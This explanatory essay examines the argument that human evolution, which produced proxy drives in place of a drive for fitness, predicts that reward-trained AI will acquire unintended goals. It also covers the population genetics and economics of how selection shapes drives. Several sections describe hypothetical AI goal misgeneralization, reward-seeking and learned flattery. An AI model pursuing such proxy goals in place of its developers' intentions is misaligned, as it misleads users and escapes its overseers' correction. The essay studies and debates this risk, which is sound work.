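# Evolution's sparse fitness signal, the drives it gave humans, and what this predicts for reinforcement learning

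## The argument from human evolution and the concepts it uses

A person who drinks diet soda and uses contraception satisfies evolved drives for sweetness and sex without getting the calories or children that led natural selection to favour those drives. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat cases like this as evidence about machines. They point out that natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced a species that wants food, sex and social standing and often pursues them with no reproductive result. They argue that AI systems, which developers train by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, may likewise come to pursue things that merely accompanied reward during training. Other writers reply that selection among genomes differs too much from neural network training to support the inference.

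Part of the dispute is about the meaning of words such as "reward" and "goal", which can describe either a creature or the process that shapes it. Much of the argument depends on which one a writer means.

### Fitness and proxy drives

Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants leave different numbers of offspring. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions, and Boudry, in *The selfish machine*, calls them the bare minimum. None of them involves foresight or purpose. A biologist who writes that selection "favours" a trait means that, over many births and deaths, individuals with the trait left more offspring than those without it.

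That tally measures fitness. If 100 carriers of a genotype in one generation leave 80 carriers in the next, the genotype has an absolute fitness of 0.8. Whether a genotype spreads depends on how its fitness compares with that of competing genotypes. One with an absolute fitness of 1.2 becomes rarer relative to one with 1.5, even while both grow in number.

Counting only an individual's own offspring leaves something out, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. William Hamilton supplied the correction in 1964. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. In the simplest case selection favours helping a relative when

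$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent common ancestor. For full sisters $r$ is one half. A woman who forgoes one child and thereby enables her sister to raise three more comes out ahead, since 1.5 exceeds 1.

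Selection shapes animals that know nothing about fitness, so biologists, following Ernst Mayr, separate proximate from ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation describes a mechanism, and an ultimate explanation describes the evolutionary history behind it. The proximate explanation for why people like sugar is that it binds to receptors on the tongue, the receptors signal to the brain, and the resulting pleasure makes the eater look for more. The ultimate explanation is that ancestors with this mechanism found more calories and left more descendants. Both explanations are correct, but it is a mistake to treat the ultimate one as a hidden motive and conclude that people drink soda because they want descendants.

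A liking for sweetness is a proxy drive, meaning a motivation aimed at something that went along with reproduction in the past rather than at reproduction itself. This link held in the ancestral environment, the range of past conditions under which selection produced the trait. The range differs from trait to trait, and a taste for sugar is far older than the human species. Diet soda breaks the link by removing only the calories. Its sweetener binds to the same receptor as sugar, so the proximate mechanism works as it always has.

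### Reward, value and credit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the system, or agent, observes its situation (the state, $s$), takes an action $a$, and receives a number, the reward $r$. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the learner into that number. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

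$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Reward differs from value. The value function, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it keeps following its policy. For example, a chess program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Capturing the opponent's queen earns it no reward, but the resulting position usually has a high value because it tends to lead to a win.

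The chess program's reward is also sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely and late, and it doesn't show which of sixty moves led to it. Working out which earlier acts caused a later outcome is called the credit assignment problem. A dense signal, which arrives often and soon after the act, makes this easier. For example, the designer could award points for every captured piece. But captures are only a proxy for winning, and the program may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

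In current AI systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the standard way to adjust them: it computes, for every weight, which small change would improve the score, and makes that change. Policy gradient methods apply this to reinforcement learning by making well-rewarded actions more probable. In the basic version, each weight $\theta$ changes in proportion to

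$$G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return $G_t$ sets how far to move. Reward therefore multiplies the update. It need not be an input to the network, and nothing in the formula makes it a goal of the network. Saying that a system was trained to maximize reward describes its history, much as an ultimate explanation does. That history does not settle whether the system wants reward, which is a question about its present mechanism.

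Animals also learn from reward within a lifetime. Their reward function comes largely from their genes, which fix the primary rewards, such as sweetness or relief from pain, that are in place before learning begins. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, describes these signals as far removed from reproduction but closely tied to behaviour. An animal doesn't have to work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that lasts the winter and permits mating in spring, because apples taste good and its brain only has to find more of them. The human case therefore contains a slow outer loop, selection over genomes, and a fast inner loop, learning within a lifetime. Critics of the comparison with AI base one of their main objections on this two-loop structure.

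### The premises

With these terms the argument takes four lines:

1. Natural selection scored human ancestors on reproduction alone (strictly, on inclusive fitness).
2. It produced humans with many proxy drives and no drive for inclusive fitness itself.
3. Training by reward resembles natural selection in the relevant respect: both retain whatever inner workings yield high-scoring behaviour, and neither checks what those inner workings aim at.
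4. Therefore AI systems trained by reward will acquire proxies too, in place of the goal that training scored.

One might object to the first premise on the grounds that evolution cannot want or score anything, so humans never had a target to miss. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, responds to this objection in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He agrees that evolution has no wishes but replies that this makes matters no better, because an AI could find human wishes just as incoherent and feel just as little bound by them.

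Soares supports the second premise mostly with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to kill you and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true maximizer of inclusive fitness would consider this close to the best possible offer, but most people find it abhorrent. Soares doesn't deny that people love their children, but he asks whether they love their children's genomes. He suggests that if children somehow moved to silicon, their parents would not think that almost everything of value had been lost. He and Yudkowsky later offered a more tempting version of the test in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the official site for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In this version, a future treatment replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's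 personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that almost all parents would eventually choose it. Other writers dispute that people are so indifferent to fitness, pointing to the size of the human population and to dynasties that planned for heirs.

The third premise, which critics and defenders argue over most, connects biology to machines. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* with the example of squirrels. A squirrel that hoards nuts has no plan to survive the winter and breed. Ancestors with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, and blind variation could produce that urge far more easily than a brain that understood winter. Gradient descent, in their account, also amplifies whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, including mechanisms that no programmer intended. They conclude that AI developers are in the position of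 natural selection, not of an engineer who designs each part for a purpose. They acknowledge in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that selection works on a small genome that must then produce a whole brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly.

The conclusion is ambiguous for AI because training involves both an intention and a score, and the two can differ. Evolution had no designer, so it involved no intention. Developers may intend a chatbot to help its users, while the reward function measures whether users press a thumbs-up button. Yudkowsky and Soares observe on the squirrel page that "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" can fit the same training data equally well.

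A trained system could miss the developers' intention in more than one way. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a robot might learn to go to the green door because the exit in training was always green. A reward-seeking system instead acts to obtain the reward or score itself, whatever the score was meant to measure. It would be the machine equivalent of the fitness maximizer that humans failed to become, and its developers would still not have what they wanted. Writers who use the human analogy do not always specify which outcome they predict. Taken literally, the analogy points more to proxies for the score, such as a drive to flatter, than to pursuit of the score itself.

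### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Will acquire" in the fourth line can carry very different amounts of confidence, and the evidence required differs accordingly.

In its weakest form, the argument is an existence proof that a process that scores only one outcome can produce a capable agent that pursues something else. One case is enough to prove this, and humans are such a case if the first two premises hold. The third premise can then be weak, requiring only that training belong to the same broad family of processes. The proof shows that we can't conclude a system values honesty just because we rewarded it for honesty, but it doesn't show how often that inference fails.

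To show that reward training will probably produce proxies, the argument must also show that training resembles selection in whatever respect caused human drives to diverge from fitness. If proxies arose because ancestral brains could not represent reproduction as a goal, it matters a great deal whether a network can represent its intended goal when training shapes its motives. If they arose because the signal was so sparse, the density of the training signal matters. The sample is also small, since it consists of one species produced by one process. Other animals have proxy drives too, but a squirrel could never have held the concept of fitness, so squirrels add little evidence about minds that could.

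The strongest claim is that divergence is nearly certain under any training method much like the present ones. The human case cannot establish this by itself, however close the resemblance, because one observed divergence is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. The claim needs another reason, for instance that extremely many goals are compatible with good performance in training and the intended goal is a tiny fraction of them. Anyone making the claim also has to show that developers could not notice a wrong goal and train it away.

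In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates whether humans diverge from fitness from how much such divergence matters. He hopes it is uncontroversial that humans do not literally optimize for fitness. He also makes a claim he calls stronger and more controversial, that the future would go badly if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness. He believes this because the best options for a powerful optimizer often lie at extremes, where concepts that nearly coincide in ordinary conditions no longer do. A small mismatch in training could then become a large one once the system has more options.

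### From evolutionary psychology to AI

The second premise predates concerns about trained networks. In the 1970s and 1980s, some anthropologists tested Darwinian ideas by counting children, assuming that people behave so as to leave as many descendants as their circumstances allow. Donald Symons, who wrote *The Evolution of Human Sexuality* (1979), objected that selection had designed psychological mechanisms for past conditions, so the number of children they yield in a modern society is weak evidence of what they are for.

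John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made the same idea a founding principle of evolutionary psychology. They wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a line Yudkowsky used as the epigraph of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). In a longer passage, which LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* reproduces, they explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and fit its behaviour to that situation. It can only leave behind mechanisms that worked in earlier situations. Earlier biologists modelled animals as fitness maximizers, but according to a comment under Soares's post, most of them understood this as a useful simplification and did not think that brains represented fitness. Tooby and Cosmides replaced the simplification with specialized mechanisms that track food, mates, offspring and kin.

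In November 2007, Yudkowsky brought the idea to readers interested in AI. *Adaptation-Executers* applies it to taste buds, which once directed people to scarce sugar and fat and now direct them to ice cream. *Thou Art Godshatter* discusses why no creature pursues fitness outright. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It would eat because it reasoned that food helps it reproduce, and it would give up candy as soon as candy became a hindrance. But brains that learned from reward existed for millions of years before brains that could plan, and adding planning to the existing rewards was a simpler evolutionary change than rebuilding everything around one explicit goal. Both posts are about where human values came from, and neither draws a conclusion about how to train AI systems.

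"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", published in 2019 by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, supplied the technical vocabulary for applying the argument to machine learning. They called the training algorithm a base optimizer and its scoring rule the base objective. Training may produce a network that itself searches for plans that serve some objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Their example was evolution, a base optimizer that produced humans, who are mesa-optimizers with a different objective. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander gives the everyday example of opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. His hunger evolved, but he worked out this way of satisfying it himself. Hubinger and his colleagues mostly posed questions about when training would produce mesa-optimizers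 and what objectives these would have. They used the human case to show that a mismatch was possible.

By 2022 the analogy had become a standard part of arguments about AI risk, and Soares wrote his post because people kept disputing its premise about humans. In *The Standard Analogy*, a 2024 dialogue, one speaker concedes that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lesson he draws.

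Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in September 2025 and gave the argument its largest audience. Its chapter on the argument is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares summarized the central example on the podcast Clearer Thinking: a taste for sugary and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they could manufacture Oreos, and better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what had helped them into a large one. The book argues that misalignment is almost certain in AI, not just possible. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, quotes its claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists among the book's explicit premises that a superintelligent AI will "almost surely" want something that destroys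 humanity as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more measured in places on the companion site. They call it "fairly likely" that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with shallow, squirrel-like drives, and they offer this as one example of how training could go wrong. They are much more confident that training will go wrong somehow than that it will go wrong in this particular way, so their case does not depend entirely on the evolutionary analogy. Critics have nonetheless treated the analogy as a main support. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply from November 2025, presents it as the book's backing for its central thesis.

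Hanson, an economist, objects that the reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones, and he doubts that later wants are completely unpredictable from past training. Commenting on a repost of his review, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for sucralose was foreseeable because any creature with limited resources needs detectors for important subgoals. Those detectors will check only a few features, so a new stimulus with those features will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument works for ice cream and contraception but would not have predicted poetry, monasticism or chess. Lieder and Grunewald agree that a mind shaped by selection will have drives that misfire in new surroundings, but disagree about whether anyone could predict which ones.

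## How much information reproduction gives to natural selection

Suppose a woman living 50,000 years ago carries a rare allele (a version of a gene) that makes her slightly hungrier than her neighbours. Over her life she digs for roots while others rest, eats something that makes her ill, quarrels over meat and steps over a snake without noticing it. She has three children, two of whom grow up, and each has an even chance of having inherited the allele. Apart from any help she gave to relatives, those two children are her only contribution to natural selection. They don't show whether any particular action, such as digging for roots or quarrelling over meat, helped or hurt her chances of reproducing.

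Her neighbours' surviving children are included in the same count, and the share of each allele in the population shifts a little from one generation to the next. This process doesn't evaluate individual acts. If the digging helped a child survive, it raised the share of every allele that child inherited, including alleles for hair colour that had nothing to do with it. A useful allele spreads more than the alleles inherited with it only because sexual reproduction puts copies of it into many bodies, alongside different genes and in different circumstances. It spreads or declines according to its average effect across all of them.

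It takes many bodies to reveal a small reproductive advantage. Suppose carriers of a gene variant average 2.02 surviving children and everyone else averages 2, a 1% advantage. If family sizes vary about as much as they would by chance, it takes around 5,000 carriers just to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.02, the size of the difference. Real family sizes vary more than that, so the true number is higher.

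### The breeder's equation and Lande's gradient

Animal breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a short formula:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per offspring, minus its average in the whole population. The heritability, $h^2$, is the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from genes whose effects add up, which is the part that offspring reliably inherit. $R$ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. Suppose adults eat 2,000 kilocalories a day on average and the parents of the next generation ate 2,050, so that $S$ is 50. With a heritability of 0.3, the children will grow up to eat 2,015 on average. The other 35 kilocalories of the parents' excess came from things they could not pass on, such as living near a good river. If the heritability were zero, average appetite would not increase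 even if half of every generation died from having too little appetite.

Traits don't evolve one at a time, because many genes affect several of them. In 1979 Russell Lande extended the formula to any number of traits:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G \, \nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the list of trait averages and $\bar{W}$ is the population's mean fitness. The gradient $\nabla \ln \bar{W}$ gives, for each trait, how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness would rise if that trait's average increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Selection climbs this gradient in the sense that it moves the trait averages in a direction that increases mean fitness. The result assumes that traits follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on the traits of others. The slope arises from differences in the number of offspring among existing individuals, without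 anyone computing it.

The matrix $G$ holds the genetic variance of each trait and the covariances between traits, and it can make a population evolve in a direction quite different from the one that raises fitness fastest. If there is no genetic variation in some direction, the population cannot move that way, however steep the slope of fitness. Covariance matters too. Suppose appetite and boldness each have a genetic variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.8 because many of the same genes raise both. If the slope is 0.1 for appetite and −0.05 for boldness, appetite changes by 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06 and boldness by 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. The population gets bolder even though boldness lowers fitness, because selection for appetite also favors genes that raise boldness. A human drive may likewise have spread without ever having helped anyone reproduce.

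### The fate of one useful allele

Lande's equation describes averages, but the fate of a single new allele depends much more on chance. Suppose a mutation that sharpens appetite and gives a 1% reproductive advantage appears in a population of 10,000 people. Each person has two copies of the gene, so the mutation is one copy among 20,000. If the population size is stable, an ordinary copy leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, and the mutation leaves 1.01. It still has about a 36% chance of leaving none, barely below the 37% for a mutation with no effect. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that the chance of such an allele eventually spreading is about twice its advantage, here 2%. The other 98% of the time it disappears, usually within a few generations.

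An allele that escapes this early danger still has a long way to go. The usual approximation for the time it takes to reach everyone is

$$t \approx \frac{2 \ln(2N)}{s}$$

where $N$ is the population size and $s$ the advantage. With these numbers it gives about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years at 25 years each. The formula assumes smooth growth from a single copy, whereas the alleles that survive tend to be the ones that had a lucky start, and correcting for this brings the average down to about 1,300 generations. Even the shorter time is more than twice as long as people have farmed.

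The mutation also has to occur. If only one particular change to one letter of DNA would raise appetite, and copying produces that error about once in 100 million times, it would occur in this population about once every 5,000 generations. With a 2% chance of spreading each time, it would have to occur fifty times on average before it spread, which would take more than six million years. But many different changes can raise appetite slightly, and a population already contains a lot of them, which is why breeders get results in a few generations.

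Genetic drift, the random rise and fall of allele frequencies, limits how small an effect selection can act on. If an allele makes up half of the 20,000 copies, chance typically moves its frequency by about 0.35 percentage points up or down each generation, while a 1% advantage raises it by 0.25 points. The random steps partly cancel and the selective ones add up, so selection has the larger total effect within a few generations. With an advantage of only $1/(2N)$, which here is 0.005%, or one extra child per 10,000 carriers, selection would need about 80,000 generations to move the frequency as far as drift does in the same time. But drift alone eliminates one version or the other in about 28,000 generations on average, so chance usually determines which version survives.

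Selection weakens gradually around this floor. An allele with an advantage of $1/(2N)$ is still about twice as likely to spread as one with no advantage. An allele with a tenth of that advantage is only 10% more likely to spread than one with none, so selection has practically no effect on it.

### Bits per generation

Several biologists have tried to measure how much information selection adds to a genome in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined a genetic make-up as containing more information the less likely it is to arise by chance. Under this definition, an allele that goes from one copy in 20,000 to all of them gains $\log_2 20{,}000$, or about 14 bits.

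Those bits have a price in deaths and missed births. Haldane had found that the number of selective deaths needed to replace one allele with another does not depend on the strength of selection, since weak selection kills fewer per generation but takes longer. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, Kimura noticed that this cost is exactly the information gained. So the rate of gain follows from how much fitness a population gives up to the replacement of alleles, a quantity geneticists call the substitutional load, $L_e$:

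$$H = \frac{L_e}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \, L_e$$

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, estimated the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation and around 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago. The estimate depends on some uncertain inputs. He took a rate of one gene replacement per 300 generations from Haldane and an estimate of hidden genetic damage from data on marriages between relatives, then combined them using a hypothesis that evolution tends to minimize the total load. The 100 million bits also imply generations of about a year and a half.

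Robert Worden derived an upper limit by a different route in 1995, and he restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He argues that if a mating pair has $N$ offspring, a species can gain at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation in the long run. Intuitively, two of the $N$ must replace the parents. With 16 offspring, one in eight survives to breed, and picking one in eight gives 3 bits. With four offspring, the limit is 1 bit. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour, so a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue has gained one bit, whatever happened in its DNA.

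All traits share this budget, so Worden limits the brain to less than one bit per generation. Two million years is about 80,000 human generations, so the brain could have gained at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, in that time. He concludes that the human brain must contain very little new design information compared with what the mammalian brain already had. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to estimate that selection among mammals provides roughly 1 bit per generation for the entire gene pool. A computer simulation did not seem to agree with the limit, and *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* leaves open whether Worden had imposed extra conditions or made a mistake.

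The physicist David MacKay had already challenged Worden in 1999. In his model a genome is a string of $G$ bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation, in line with the older estimates. If parents also mix their genomes, it gains on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits. Fitness in a randomly mixed population has a spread of about $\sqrt{G}$, so removing the lower half raises the average by roughly that much, and mixing then restores much of the spread for the next round. For a genome of $10^8$ bits, that is around 10,000 bits per generation. Without sex, good mutations that arise in different families can never end up in the same body, so selection can only act on whole genomes.

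Worden thinks the model is useless for real organisms because the benefits of good genes don't simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. This is a fair complaint, but multiplying benefits doesn't by itself undermine the model. MacKay's survivors depend only on how individuals rank, and the ranking would be the same if each good gene multiplied fitness by the same factor. The real problem for the model is genes that help in some genomes and harm in others.

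*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes how counting the letters under selection can greatly overestimate the information that selection has put into a genome. It uses a standard model in which the effect of each DNA letter may depend on other letters. With no such interactions, selection eventually sets every letter to its best value. When every letter interacts with every other, a genome that starts as 5 million random letters gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would lower fitness. Counting the letters under selection would credit this genome with 10 million bits, even though selection changed only about one letter in 300,000. Real genomes are somewhere between the two extremes.

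The most general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the outcomes a population is likely to reach under selection with those it would reach by mutation and drift alone, and count the difference, $D$, in bits. They prove that the gain per generation cannot exceed

$$\Delta D \le k N C$$

where $C$ measures how much relative fitness varies within the population, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This ceiling is about $N$ times higher than those of Kimura and Worden. The earlier calculations left chance out, which amounts to assuming strong selection, and strong selection is wasteful. If only carriers of an allele may breed, the allele takes over in one generation, but most of the cost goes into making it win quickly instead of making it win at all. Weak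 selection can yield up to $N$ bits for the same cost.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, where the good version of each gene gave a 1% advantage. That advantage is below the drift floor in such a small population, and each gene ended up only slightly more likely than chance to be the good version, a gain of 0.088 bits. The gain across all 1,000 genes was 88 bits, and the trait they jointly controlled ended up far from where chance would have left it. So the drift floor applies to individual genes, and a trait that depends on many genes can evolve even when drift largely determines which version of each gene spreads.

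With a population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, Hledík and colleagues' formula allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would add up to a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains. Worden's limit is probably still too low, since he concedes that his derivation was not rigorous, and Hledík and colleagues have a proof. But the two define information differently, and a higher limit doesn't tell us how close any real species came to it.

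### One life and a whole population

These numbers bear on the objection that reproduction isn't a sparse signal. According to this objection, one child more or less at the end of a life is little feedback, but a population produces thousands of lives per generation and selection filters them at several stages. Some infants die, some adults never find a mate, and some couples have few children. Stevan Arnold and Michael Wade showed in 1984 how to divide the total selection on a trait into such episodes and measure each separately.

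This is correct as a point about quantity. Selection acts on thousands of alleles in thousands of bodies at the same time, and the maximum information it can gain rises with the size of the population. The delay also varies widely. An allele that stops newborns from suckling disappears with its first carriers, within days of their birth. One that makes a thirty-year-old care slightly too much about rank may take thousands of generations to decline, unless drift eliminates or fixes it first.

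However, more lives and more filters do not help with credit assignment within a life. A biologist can measure survival and mating success separately, but an allele's frequency responds only to their combined effect. If an allele raises mating success by 5% and lowers survival by 4%, it spreads as though it had a single advantage of 0.8% (1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008). Each filter also acts on a whole body and everything that body has done so far, so when a child dies of a fever, its good habits are lost along with its bad ones.

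The person whose life produced this information also can't use it, because it accumulates in the gene pool over generations. A hungry woman who finds an unfamiliar berry has to decide that day whether to eat it.

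## Why selection favours drives for intermediate goals

Suppose the woman with the unfamiliar berry wanted only to have descendants. She would not care how the berry tasted, and would eat it only if she expected it to leave her with more surviving children. To predict this, she would need to know how berries affect the body and how a mother's health affects her children years later. Nobody in her group knows these things, so she would have to learn them from how her own children fared.

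The economist Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that people who valued only descendants would learn badly, because they would have too few descendants to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, call this a small-sample problem. In Robson's model, people must learn from experience which foods are best for them where they live, and counting descendants is a very slow way to do that.

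A standard sample-size calculation shows how slow. Suppose 70% of children survive on one diet and 71% on another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and a 20% risk of missing a real one. At those error rates, the number of children they need on each diet is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.71 \times 0.29)}{(0.71 - 0.70)^2} \approx 32{,}600$$

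where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. A mother who raised three children on each diet would see the better diet come out ahead about 33% of the time and behind about 31% of the time, with a tie in the remaining cases. Larger effects don't help her much. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290 children per diet, and even a diet that raised survival from 50% to 90% would take 17.

One woman has too few children to notice that a better diet raises their chance of survival from 70% to 71%, but selection can act on the difference. The increase is a reproductive advantage of 1.4%, and over many generations thousands of people can carry an allele for liking the sweet food in the better diet. A woman who inherits this liking only has to learn where and when to find sweet food, and she gets feedback on that at every meal, perhaps a thousand times a year.

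### Likes and dislikes that correct a person's judgement

Robson considers the problem of learning from too few births. Samuelson and Swinkels consider someone who already has beliefs about what her actions will lead to, and ask whether liking or disliking the actions themselves would still help her leave more descendants.

In their model a person gets a single opportunity, such as a chance to eat. If she takes it, she survives to reproduce with probability $p$, and if she refuses, with probability $q$. Eating can be the worse choice, for instance when a jealous rival guards the food. She sees imperfect clues about both probabilities and converts each clue into an estimate by the same rule. Let $\delta$ be her estimate of $p$ minus her estimate of $q$, and let $\Delta$ be the true difference, $p - q$. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to her, and the act of eating is worth $y$. She therefore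 eats when

$$y + \delta > 0$$

A pure desire for descendants is the case $y = 0$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of $y$ that makes her survive to reproduce most often satisfies

$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The condition means that, with the best $y$, eating and refusing turn out equally well on average when she is exactly undecided. A pure desire for descendants is therefore best if and only if $E[\Delta \mid \delta = 0] = 0$, meaning that options that look equally good to her are equally good on average. A person who interprets her clues correctly meets this requirement even if the clues are poor, and any liking for food would then only make her choices worse. A person who misreads them would meet it only if her errors happened to cancel out when the options look equally good to her.

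Suppose that, in one of their examples, the woman knows exactly her chance $p$ of surviving to reproduce if she eats, and $p$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Her chance if she goes hungry is always one third, but she doesn't know this and relies on an estimate that is just a random number between 0 and 1. If she cares only about surviving to reproduce, she succeeds 50% of the time. With the best liking for food, $y = 1/3$, she succeeds 52.5% of the time. If she knew exactly how dangerous hunger was, she would succeed 55.6% of the time. The liking therefore closes a little under half of the gap between 50% and 55.6%, even though it teaches her nothing about hunger.

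She is too optimistic about hunger in this example, since her guesses average one half. But the argument doesn't depend on this bias. In another example, the person's estimates of both options are right on average, and selection still favours attaching a value to the act, because her errors don't cancel out when the two options are close.

The strength of a drive in this model depends on how badly people judge an act, as well as on how much the act matters. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. Now suppose the true advantage of an act averages $a + b\delta$, where $\delta$ is the person's own estimate and $b$ measures how much that estimate is worth. The best strength for the drive, $y$, is then $a/b$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, $y$ is 0.2, which is a weak drive. If her estimate is worth much less, with $b = 0.05$, $y$ is 2.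 No estimate of hers could outweigh a drive that strong, so she always performs the act. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as a real case. People can hold off a blink for a few seconds, but hardly anyone ever has good evidence that it would be wise to go on longer.

Samuelson and Swinkels are mainly interested in temptation. A hunter who thinks a trip is unusually dangerous is probably right, because game and predators change quickly and she has been watching them. She is less likely to be right when she thinks she can safely leave a piece of meat in front of her uneaten, because famine can follow many good years and one life offers little evidence about famines. A liking for meat strong enough to make her eat it anyway would also send her on hunts that are too dangerous. She does better with a moderate liking for meat plus discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten, because the discomfort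 doesn't affect her decision to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry.

In this model, a drive regularly overrules a person's best judgement about her own reproduction, even in the environment where the drive evolved, and she has more descendants because it does. The resulting inner conflict is therefore neither an evolutionary error nor simply a result of living in surroundings unlike those of our ancestors, although diet soda and contraception can give the impression that drives began to conflict with reproduction only when technology changed.

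Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can produce a preference much more easily than it can improve people's beliefs. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can act on the difference, however complicated the ways carrots affect how many grandchildren people have. To produce a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A, selection would have to search through vastly more possibilities. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would still probably guide people less well than their tastes do. Worden's limit of 10 kilobytes of new brain design is equivalent to about five pages of text. Even if the true limit were a hundred times higher, most of the summary would not fit.

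### Inherited information and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people reason correctly from what they know but don't know everything relevant. Some relevant facts have stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as that fatty food is a vital source of energy, so selection can build a response to them into the genome. Other facts are local, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks, and only the person on the spot can observe them. The best action depends on both kinds of facts, but the person has conscious access only to the local ones.

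Rayo and Robson prove that a person who inherits a suitable set of likes and dislikes, and works out for herself how to satisfy them, chooses the same action she would choose if she had all the information. They also prove that, coincidences aside, a desire for offspring alone does not lead her to that action. That desire would be the best motive if she knew the inherited facts too, but Rayo and Robson dismiss this as unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing, for instance, that a mate's immune system affects the health of the children, though people do seem to find the smell of compatible mates pleasant. A genome could also, in principle, specify the right action for every local situation, but the list of instructions would be immense, and the person would be an automaton with no reason to think about anything.

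Their simplest example has fitness fall with the square of the distance between what a person does, $x$, and what would have been ideal. Call the action that inherited information recommends $s$. The best motive is then

$$U = f - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(x - s)^2$$

where $f$ is fitness and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total precision that comes from the inherited information. The second term is a drive that pulls her toward $s$.

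Suppose the woman is deciding how much to eat in a day. The estimate from past selection is 2,500 kilocalories, and her own estimate from her surroundings is 2,000. If the inherited information is four times as precise as hers, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the best estimate is 2,400. The drive then gets four times the weight of her desire for offspring, and she settles on exactly 2,400 as a compromise. She enjoys eating about 2,500 kilocalories without knowing that this was the right amount for her ancestors.

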